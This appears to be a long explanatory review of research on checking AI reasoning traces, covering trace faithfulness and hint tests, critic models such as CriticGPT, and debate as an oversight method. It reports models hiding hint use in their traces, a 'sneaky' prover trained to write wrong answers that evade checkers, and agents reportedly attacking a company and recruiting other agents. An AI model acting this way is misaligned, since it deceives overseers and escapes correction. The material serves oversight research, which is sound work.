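Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, analysed results from 125 undergraduates who each reviewed ten solutions to school mathematics problems. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, such as a miscalculation or a missing step. The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Each student saw the solutions in one of four layouts, assigned at random.

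| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of simplified computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram linking the quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People did significantly better at both tasks with each of the three interactive layouts than with plain text, but the differences in time were not significant. The paper prints the same overall test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, probably because of a copying error, but it reports separate figures for the comparisons between layouts.

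A student who called every solution wrong would have been right 90% of the time, more often than any of the groups. Some of the improvement in verdicts could therefore come from greater suspicion. The figures for identifying the faulty step are better evidence, because suspicion alone isn't enough to locate a mistake. Each student saw only one correct solution, so we can learn little from the experiment about how often the layouts lead people to reject good work.

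All three interactive layouts listed the problem's key numbers beside the solution and used the same colour for a quantity wherever it appeared. These shared features may explain much of the gain, since the three layouts' results did not differ significantly from each other. A reviewer without special software could get some of the same benefit by listing the numbers in the question before reading the solution.

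These solutions had only four to seven steps, and the students could have solved the problems themselves. Real traces can be far longer. Felder and colleagues cite a small reasoning model that averages more than 15,000 tokens on mathematics questions.

### Right answers with invalid steps

People in these studies looked for errors by reading. A program can check a trace more thoroughly if it has a record of what a correct solution must use. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) checked traces this way in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems. The iGSM generator records which quantities in each problem depend on which others.

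In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine). The question asks how many organs a salt marsh has. A valid trace adds the glands and ilea to find the number of organs in each manatee, then multiplies by the number of manatees. iGSM keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, so the recorded answer is 14. If a model instead adds the 18 ilea to the number of manatees, the step makes no sense, but the total and the final answer are still right because there are also 21 manatees.

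The checking program rejects this step because the program checks whether each step uses the right quantities, as well as whether the arithmetic is correct. It also requires the trace to define each quantity before using it and to end with the quantity in the question.

The researchers trained a small model (124 million parameters) only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several difficulty levels, including some harder than any in its training.

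| Operations in the problem | Answers correct | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces that pass every format and arithmetic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 19 of 20 |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 200 of 256 |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 384 of 750 |

Most of the traces in the last column fail because a step uses the wrong quantity. A reviewer who only checked the arithmetic would have approved those traces. Failures also become more common as problems get harder, so testing traces on routine work may overstate how reliable they are on harder problems.

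The model was very small and worked on artificial problems, and Puduppully and colleagues caution against applying the percentages to leading systems. But the model had learned only from valid traces and had no incentive to hide anything, so these failures can occur without bad examples or deception.

A trace can help a model even when it doesn't make sense. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace. The resulting model never produced a valid trace, but it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model that answered without any trace. But models trained on traces from unrelated problems seem to have gained nothing from them. They solved 82% of problems within the training range, compared with 88% for the model without a trace.

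Brevity is also poor evidence of careful reasoning, because the models had largely learned the style of their training examples. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained on traces without unnecessary steps produced traces without them 99.9% of the time, compared with only 40% for a model trained on traces that calculated everything in the problem.

### What happens when training rewards only the answer

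Published methods for training reasoning models mostly reward correct final answers and ignore the steps. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training produces reasoning traces that someone else could use to reach the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics problem.

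To test a trace, the researchers deleted the answer from it and had a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, answer once with the question and the trace, and once with the trace alone. If the two answers matched, they counted the trace as sufficient, because a complete trace should already contain everything the verifier needs from the question.

Sufficiency fell during training on 17 of the 40 tasks. It improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On one task, which involved rotating, cropping and otherwise altering grids of numbers, the traces shrank to vague plans that didn't show the grid after each change, even though accuracy could still improve.

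The test is lenient, because a trace can pass without containing every step, or even when the verifier's answer is wrong both times. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because it means even a capable model could not tell from the trace what the answer was. A human reader would presumably struggle too.

### Testing whether the trace produced the answer

To test whether a trace is faithful, researchers plant a hint, like the figure on the order form, and check whether the model reports using it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a typical version with four-choice questions. For each question, the researchers pick one of the three wrong options at random and write six hints that point to it. In one hint, a Stanford professor believes the option is correct. In another, the automated grading system expects that letter. In a third, the option comes from someone who gained unauthorised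 access to the answer key.

The model answers each question with and without the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) scores only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, because the others show no sign that the hint mattered. A second model reads the trace and judges whether the first one acknowledged the hint. A keyword search would be less reliable, because a model can mention a hint without relying on it.

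Suppose the model changes its answer on 30 of 100 questions when given the hint, and acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30 traces. Its faithfulness score is 40%. That score does not cover the other 70 traces, and some of the 30 changes may have been random.

According to *Thought Branches* (2025), tests of this kind by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that a hint can change a model's answers even when the model never mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) used the same six types of hint but worded some of them more bluntly. The answer-key hint, for example, told the model outright to use the information. *Lie to Me* warns that such wording may make models more likely both to follow a hint and to acknowledge it. A higher score than in 2025 would therefore not show that models had become more faithful.

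*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to look more closely at one option and find reasons for choosing it. Those reasons would produce the answer, but the trace would not show why the model considered them. A reviewer would still want to know about the hint, because it could have led the model to a wrong answer.

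*Thought Branches* examines how hints influence a model by restarting it from different points in its reasoning trace and comparing the final answers. This can show whether a hint affected the reasoning at one point, such as when the model framed the question, or slightly throughout. If the influence was spread out, a reviewer might not find any single sentence that looks wrong.

### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

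Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can read a model's reasoning and tell which steps influenced later ones. They took reasoning traces for simple mathematics problems from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a particular later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it.

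Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. For each question, they chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one, and they could see how the later sentence read when the correct earlier sentence was removed. They were correct 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and the group's most popular choice was right on only 40% of questions. People who spent longer on a question did no better.

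In one of these traces, the problem is about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option repeated the sprint details from the problem, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model instead discussed what it should find first.

This example suggests that the test may exaggerate the problem. Removing a sentence that repeats the question often changes nothing, because the same facts are still in the question. Removing a filler phrase may change what the model writes next without changing its final answer. The low scores are good evidence that people can't reconstruct how a model generates text, but weaker evidence that they misjudge which facts the answer depends on.

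Yu and colleagues measured the influence on the answer itself. They cut each trace short at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability it gave to the answer it had eventually chosen. If *p*ₖ is that probability after the first *k* tokens and the full trace has *T* tokens, the causal importance of the trace is:

(1/*T*) × the sum, for *k* from 1 to *T*, of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*ₜ)

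Here *p*ₜ is the probability after the full trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. If a model is 95% sure of its answer at the start of the trace and stays that way, its trace scores close to zero.

Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. The researchers also trained models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where traces ended with both low causal importance and low sufficiency, these models were about as accurate as the ones that reasoned, so anyone reading those traces would have been studying text that wasn't needed to reach that accuracy. On tasks where at least one score was high, reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points.

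### Using traces to catch misbehaviour

An incomplete trace can still help people catch misbehaviour. Puduppully and colleagues discuss a 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators read the agents' raw traces and reported that the agents had coordinated and recruited other agents into risky experiments. If a model writes down a plan to cheat, people should investigate even if the trace omits other things. But a trace without such a plan is weak evidence that the model behaved well.

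Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can detect misbehaviour, for example by reading a model's traces. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

### Training models to show checkable working

Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, judges whether they are correct.

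In each round, the developers first train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then train the prover in two roles. A "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover earns them for wrong solutions that it accepts. The verifier trains on both kinds of solution in the next round, so it gradually learns to reject the sneaky prover's wrong solutions. The idea is that if a weak model can reliably check a solution, a person probably can too.

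The researchers tested this on people with limited time. As the models' training went on, people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The helpful prover's solutions were more legible, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get answers right. The sneaky prover's results also show that developers can train a model to write wrong solutions that people find harder to catch.

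Yu and colleagues' more recent experiments suggest that the loss of accuracy is avoidable, at least on some tasks. They chose eight tasks on which traces had scored close to zero for both sufficiency and causal importance. Before the usual training, they showed the model example traces by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, that explained each solution as if to a student. Sufficiency ended at less than 0.1 without any examples, about 0.65 with 64 and about 0.75 with 512. Final accuracy was also higher with more examples.

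They also added a reward for sufficiency or causal importance to the usual reward for a correct answer. Either addition improved the traces on both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could have raised its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its trace, but sufficiency still improved in a stricter test that removed such repetition.

These models were much smaller than leading systems. The evidence about readers is also weaker than in Kirchner and colleagues' work, because GPT-4o-mini, rather than people, checked the traces. A trace that satisfies GPT-4o-mini may not be easier for a person to check.

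### A procedure for reading a trace

The reviewer needs the original trace for these steps, because a summary may omit the faulty part of the reasoning. Asking for the full trace is worthwhile if the decision matters.

1. Read the question before the trace. List the facts and numbers it provides, along with anything that suggests a particular answer, such as the figure on the order form. Make a rough estimate of the answer if possible.
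2. Find the model's first complete answer and its final one. Much of the text between them may be repeated checking, which made up 65% and 88% of the steps in two of Felder and colleagues' three traces. If the two answers differ, find the step that changed the result.
3. Work backwards from the final answer. For each number it relies on, find out where the number came from and whether it is the right quantity for that step. Then recalculate it from the figures in the question.
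4. Look for doubts that disappear. In one trace that Chen and colleagues' participants examined, the model was unsure about a baseball player's statistics but later treated them as established, without any new evidence. Check facts like these in an outside source.
5. If a tool has marked suspicious steps, start with those, but also check the unmarked steps that the answer depends on.

A trace that passes all these checks may still leave out something important, such as a condition the model never considered. The checks can provide strong evidence that a calculation is right if all its facts come from the question. They provide much weaker evidence for a medical or legal answer, where the reviewer may not know what a complete argument would include.

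The checks also don't show that the trace produced the answer. To test that, the reviewer has to change something and run the model again. In the poster example, the reviewer could raise the set-up charge to £40 and leave £120 on the order form. A model that does the calculation should now answer £130. If it still answers £120 over several runs, it is probably copying the form, even if its working looks convincing.

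## Using AI critics and debates to bring out errors

AI systems can help a reviewer find mistakes in an answer or a reasoning trace. In critique, a model reads a question and an answer and lists possible errors, and the reviewer checks each one. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a reviewer, usually called the judge, decides between them.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT wrote a Python function that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether a file's path began with those characters. A critic model quoted that check and flagged it as insecure. A programmer can confirm this in a minute by trying a file in "/safedir2", a different folder whose name begins the same way, but noticing the problem without the critic's hint is harder.

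### Critics that list possible errors

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. One of their stories takes place in the video game Minecraft, but the summary describes only a medieval kingdom. A useful critique would be that the summary should mention the game.

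In the main experiment, reviewers wrote as many criticisms of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Reviewers who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more problems and took only slightly longer. They found something to criticise in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for reviewers working alone.

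A longer list of criticisms could mean that reviewers were accepting false ones. To check this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, then judge which of the reviewers' criticisms were valid. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the criticisms valid with help and 73% without, so the help led reviewers to more real problems without making their criticisms much less reliable.

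Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws. Most of the additional problems they found were minor, and many were omissions from the summary. So if a critic reports no serious problems, that is weak evidence that an answer is sound.

The same model wrote and criticised the summaries, so it might have overlooked the same things in both roles. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but were also better at criticising their own work. They also compared how well models could tell that a summary was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw, and found no clear sign that the gap was smaller in larger models. This suggests that models recognise some flaws that do not appear in their critiques.

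### CriticGPT and the cost of false alarms

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to find bugs in short programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the contractors would rate highly.

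Inserting the bugs told contractors what to look for in a critique. They agreed with each other less when they compared critiques of unaltered code, where nobody knew what the critique should contain. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) similarly argues for testing critics on solutions whose errors experts have already identified and confirmed.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

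But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. In another test, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques. The edited critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone. Compared with CriticGPT's originals, they contained fewer invented bugs but were no more thorough. Contractors deleted comments more often than they added them, so they apparently helped mainly by removing false or trivial complaints.

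The researchers could adjust how many comments CriticGPT made. For each program, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of:

predicted rating + bonus × number of passages it commented on

A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would produce the best training data.

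The best balance between catching more errors and having fewer comments to check depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Suppose 100 programs each contain one serious bug. A critic that makes two comments per program catches 50 of the bugs, and one that makes five comments per program catches 70. Reviewers have to check 200 comments from the first critic and 500 from the second, so they make 15 extra checks for each of the 20 extra bugs caught. That might be worthwhile for software in a medical device but not for a script that someone will run once.

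CriticGPT also found problems outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer read the critique and substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check of "flawless" answers without critiques, second reviewers lowered the rating by a similar amount only 6% of the time. CriticGPT therefore helped to pick out answers worth a second look. However, the difference between the two rates is an imperfect measure of how much critiques help reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

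These programs were short, and the researchers did not test bugs that depend on several distant parts of a program. Today's models write much larger programs and are probably much better at finding bugs. But reviewers still have to separate real errors from false alarms, as they do with ReasonDiag's flags on reasoning traces.

### When several reviewers read the same critique

A detailed critique can also determine which issues reviewers think about. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small test in which four people rated a machine-learning paper after reading the same AI critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. If all the reviewers rely on the same critique, their agreement is little evidence that they are right. The test illustrates this risk, but one paper is too few to establish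 anything.

To limit this effect, an organisation can ask reviewers to note any problems they find before they see the critique. It can also give them critiques from different models, which are less likely to all miss the same problems.

Another proposal is to have AI systems criticise the critiques. A reviewer who can't tell whether an answer is right, or whether a critique of it is right, might be able to judge a critique of that critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that this helped in experiments with people. The paper suggests that each round replaces a judgment about details with a comparison between two positions, and that people are often better at comparisons. But each round takes the reviewer further from the original answer, and if the first critic misses an error, the later rounds may never mention it.

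### How a debate works

In debate, each AI system has a reason to look for faults in what the other says. The version that Julian Michael's group tested in 2023 works as follows:

1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers and estimates how likely each is to be right.
2. Each debater receives one of the answers and writes an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, and the debaters reply in turn. They can quote from a source, and the software marks quotations that match it word for word.
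4. After each round, the judge updates the estimates and decides whether to continue.
5. When the judge stops, the latest estimates become the verdict.

In the roundabout example, the council officer could ask whether Northfield's roundabouts reduced injury crashes. The first debater argues that they did, because crashes fell by 30% after the council replaced the traffic lights. The second quotes figures from nearby towns that kept their lights, where crashes fell by about as much. The officer asks the first debater for evidence that the roundabouts made a difference beyond this general fall. If the debater has none, the officer should reject the claim. The officer does not need to know in advance that other towns are relevant, because the second debater has an incentive to mention them.

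Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a false argument with 1,000 steps. The judge can't check them all, but the honest debater can point to a false one. The debate then focuses on that step, so the judge has to check only a small part of the argument. If false answers usually lose, developers can reward AI systems for winning debates and expect them to become more truthful. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests debate as a training method.

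The claim that lies are harder to defend could fail even when the honest debater knows what is wrong. The false answer may be simple and fit what the judge already believes, while the correction takes several unfamiliar steps. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on the judge as well as the debaters, so experiments with people matter.

### Arguments too large to refute

The main theoretical objection to debate is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater hides an error so well that neither side can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates it with an example about prime numbers from earlier work by Barnes.

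Suppose debater A falsely claims that a 300-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two different large primes. To support this claim, A divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false, because exactly one of the two primes is smaller than the square root.

Debater B can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. The ranges are too large to search, so neither debater knows which claim is false. If the rules require B to name the false claim, B has to guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

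In this example, B could also show the judge the test. The problem is more serious when B has good reason to think an answer is wrong but cannot give that reason in a form the judge can check. For instance, B might recognise that an engineering design is faulty from experience with thousands of similar designs, but be unable to locate the fault.

In prover-estimator debate, A still divides the argument into smaller claims, but B estimates how likely each one is to be true instead of having to name the false one. B could give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true. These estimates imply one false claim on average, so A has not shown that the number is prime. To do so, A would have to show that some of B's estimates are wrong, which A can't do without knowing more than B about where the factor is.

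Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win this kind of debate without far more computing power than a dishonest one. One assumption is that very small changes in the estimates would not change the conclusion. The proof concerns idealised debaters, and does not show whether people could follow such a debate or whether real AI systems would make good enough estimates.

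### Short debates that made no difference

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text well wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges, who had limited time to look at the text, were no more accurate when they read the two arguments.

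A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a written reply to each argument. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some people. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer arguing for the wrong answer quoted a passage about the ship's "masters" and suggested that they were probably bounty hunters. The reply was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

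Judges had up to five minutes for each decision and could always see the story and the selected quotations. They gave the right answer 74.8% of the time without the arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments, and 72.2% with the opening arguments and the replies. These differences were not statistically significant. The arguments also made no significant difference when the researchers changed the scoring so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

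The judges in this experiment could already see the writers' selected quotations and look through the story for more, so the arguments could add little except interpretation. The judges also could not question the writers. The result is good evidence against adding a short exchange of arguments to material that reviewers can already look through, but weaker evidence against longer debates about material they cannot see. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, in which people read two AI outputs supporting opposite verdicts, also found no clear benefit.

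### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate on difficult questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Judges saw only the parts of a story that debaters chose to quote. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team, who stood in for future AI systems. Other sessions used GPT-4 as the debater. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for a randomly assigned answer.

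| Who argued | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 (debate) | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| One GPT-4 (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human debaters, judges were significantly more accurate in debate than in consultancy and needed fewer rounds. Their accuracy in debate came fairly close to the estimated ceiling of 92.5%, even though the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. With GPT-4 debaters, the researchers found no difference between the two procedures.

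Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with only 13% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was also poor at finding useful quotations. Michael and colleagues suggest that debate may become more valuable as AI systems get better at arguing, because single consultants would then mislead people more often. Their results fit this idea, but the study compared students with one early model and did not follow AI systems as they improved.

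In 46% of the debates that the judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In a third, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters couldn't respond to the reasoning behind the verdict. Requiring one more round in those cases would be an easy way to improve debates.

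Judges were also too confident. The researchers scored them using this formula:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who said "50%" at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, while judges in the other three settings averaged between −1.16 and −1.24. The judges in those three settings chose the right answer at least 74% of the time but still scored worse than a judge who said "50%" and stopped. The formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. For example, a judge who is 99% confident every time but right only 80% of the time scores about −1.34, even without extra rounds.

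Khan and colleagues also gave debaters a text that the judges could not see, but used AI debaters throughout. More persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts. So AI debaters can help when they bring out evidence that people lack. In both experiments, though, the story contained the answer, and the software could confirm quotations from it. Judges of a disputed medical or economic claim may have no such source.

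### Judges who already hold a view

People often have opinions about the claims that AI systems make, whereas few have opinions about an obscure science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. The researchers recruited some whose views matched the scientific consensus and others who were sceptical of it.

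| Judges' views and procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. Mainstream judges reached significantly better verdicts with debate than with consultancy, mostly because consultancy made their judgments worse. For sceptical judges, the difference was not significant. So, at least on these claims, debate did not just confirm what each group already believed.

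### An experiment with 507 people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), accepted at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, gives prior beliefs a larger role. It covers ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft.

The researchers first asked participants to choose between two general statements, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They aimed for roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect choices, and randomly removed some responses when one group was too large. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, or that the government funded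 exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will probably find the second statement more plausible, although the first is true.

Next, most participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Each copy defended one of the specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Other participants questioned a single copy, which argued for a statement the researchers had assigned. Everyone then answered again. Each person judged only one question and was not allowed to look anything up.

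The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They excluded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed others for balance. After reading a debate, some participants also discussed the question with other participants or with two AI models.

| Procedure | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
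| Assigned consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote of three (72 groups) | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Debate, confidence-weighted vote of three (72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

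The gains from debate alone and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant, while the other changes in accuracy were not. The third row tests whether people could apply what they had learned to a related question. Their final accuracy was similar to that of people who answered that question under debate, but the margin of error on the difference was about 14 points, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit carries over.

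### Why the low starting point matters

The judges in the first row started at 41.3% accuracy, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The false statements were designed to sound plausible, and about half of these judges had begun with a false belief about the subject. Debate could therefore raise their accuracy just by making them doubt that belief. If it had left all 92 judges guessing, their accuracy would have risen by about 9 percentage points, more than half of the observed gain.

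Their final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. But the way people changed their minds suggests that the debates did more than create doubt. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) switched to the right one. Only 4 (11%) of the 38 who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. If the debates had unsettled people at random, these shares should have been similar, as they were in consultancy, where 16 of 39 people (41%) switched to the right answer and 18 of 41 (44%) switched to the wrong one.

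Most of the benefit of reading a debate went to people who began with a false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so they were still wrong more often than right. For people with a true general belief, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own.

The comparison with consultancy is also less clear than it looks in the table. Accuracy improved more with debate, but the consultancy group started ten points higher, partly because 48 of its 80 members held a true general belief. The debate group finished 8.9 points ahead, with a margin of error of about 15, so this experiment alone does not show that debate leads to better final verdicts. In consultancy, people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 while their accuracy stayed about the same. This is worrying because the consultant argued for whichever side it was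 assigned.

The experiment also did not compare debate with open consultancy, in which the AI chooses its own answer. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, answered about 85% of the specific questions correctly before reading any debate. People who accepted its answers would have done much better than any human group in the table. Accepting a model's answers works only if the model is knowledgeable and honest, and oversight is most important when people can't assume this. But when people know a model is accurate, replacing its answer with a lay judge's verdict could make the results worse.

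The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have experts check them, and none of the statements required long reasoning. The results therefore apply more to unfamiliar facts than to complicated technical work.

### Juries and voting

Carro and colleagues formed voting groups after the experiment by combining the answers of three people who had read the same debate but had not discussed it. They counted the answers both by simple majority and with each vote weighted by the person's stated confidence. In the weighted vote, if two people choose the first statement with confidence of 40 each and a third chooses the second with confidence of 95, the second statement wins by 95 to 80.

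In this experiment, more confident people were more often right. Of everyone who answered the debated question after reading the debate, including those who went on to a discussion, 61.3% were right. Among those who were at least 75% confident, 74.0% were right. However, weighting votes helped only slightly, giving the right answer in 47 of 72 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority.

Voting helps only if the individual judges are right more often than not. If three judges each have a 57.6% chance of being right and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 61% of the time. If each has a 44% chance, the majority will be right only 41% of the time. Shared false beliefs can make a majority vote less accurate than a single judge.

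A jury's accuracy therefore depends heavily on who is in it. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 86.1% of groups where most people held a true general belief, but in only 44.4% of groups where most held a false one. An organisation could choose reviewers with different backgrounds so that they are less likely to share a mistaken belief. It could also consult an expert when the vote is split or confidence is low.

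Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Collecting votes separately takes less effort and avoids making people more confident in answers that have not improved.

### Why AI judges gave different results

The researchers also ran debates before AI judges. These models already knew many of the answers, so debate had less room to help them.

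| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B (a small open model) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were significant. Debate can evidently help some AI judges and badly mislead others.

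The researchers told some AI judges to adopt a false general belief, so that they would imitate people with mistaken beliefs. Under these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. People with false beliefs had become more accurate after debate. The researchers had told the AI judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to change it if they saw strong enough reasons. Some of these results may therefore reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions rather than how it weighed evidence.

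Discussion among AI judges worked best when the judges differed. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven that mixed models and assigned personas, discussion without a required consensus raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers varied the models and personas together, so they could not tell which made the difference. Adding more judges to a panel did not reliably improve results.

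*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers one explanation for such mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, it found that debate helped AI judges only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, the debaters had little useful information to offer. Because the judges were AI models, an organisation that plans to use human reviewers still has to test debates on people.

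### Choosing between critique and debate

| | Critique | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time | Depends on the number of comments and how long each takes to check | Depends on the number of rounds; sessions in Michael and colleagues' study averaged about 1,000 words |
| Knowledge needed | Enough to confirm or reject a specific error | Enough to follow both arguments and see whether a reply answers the objection |
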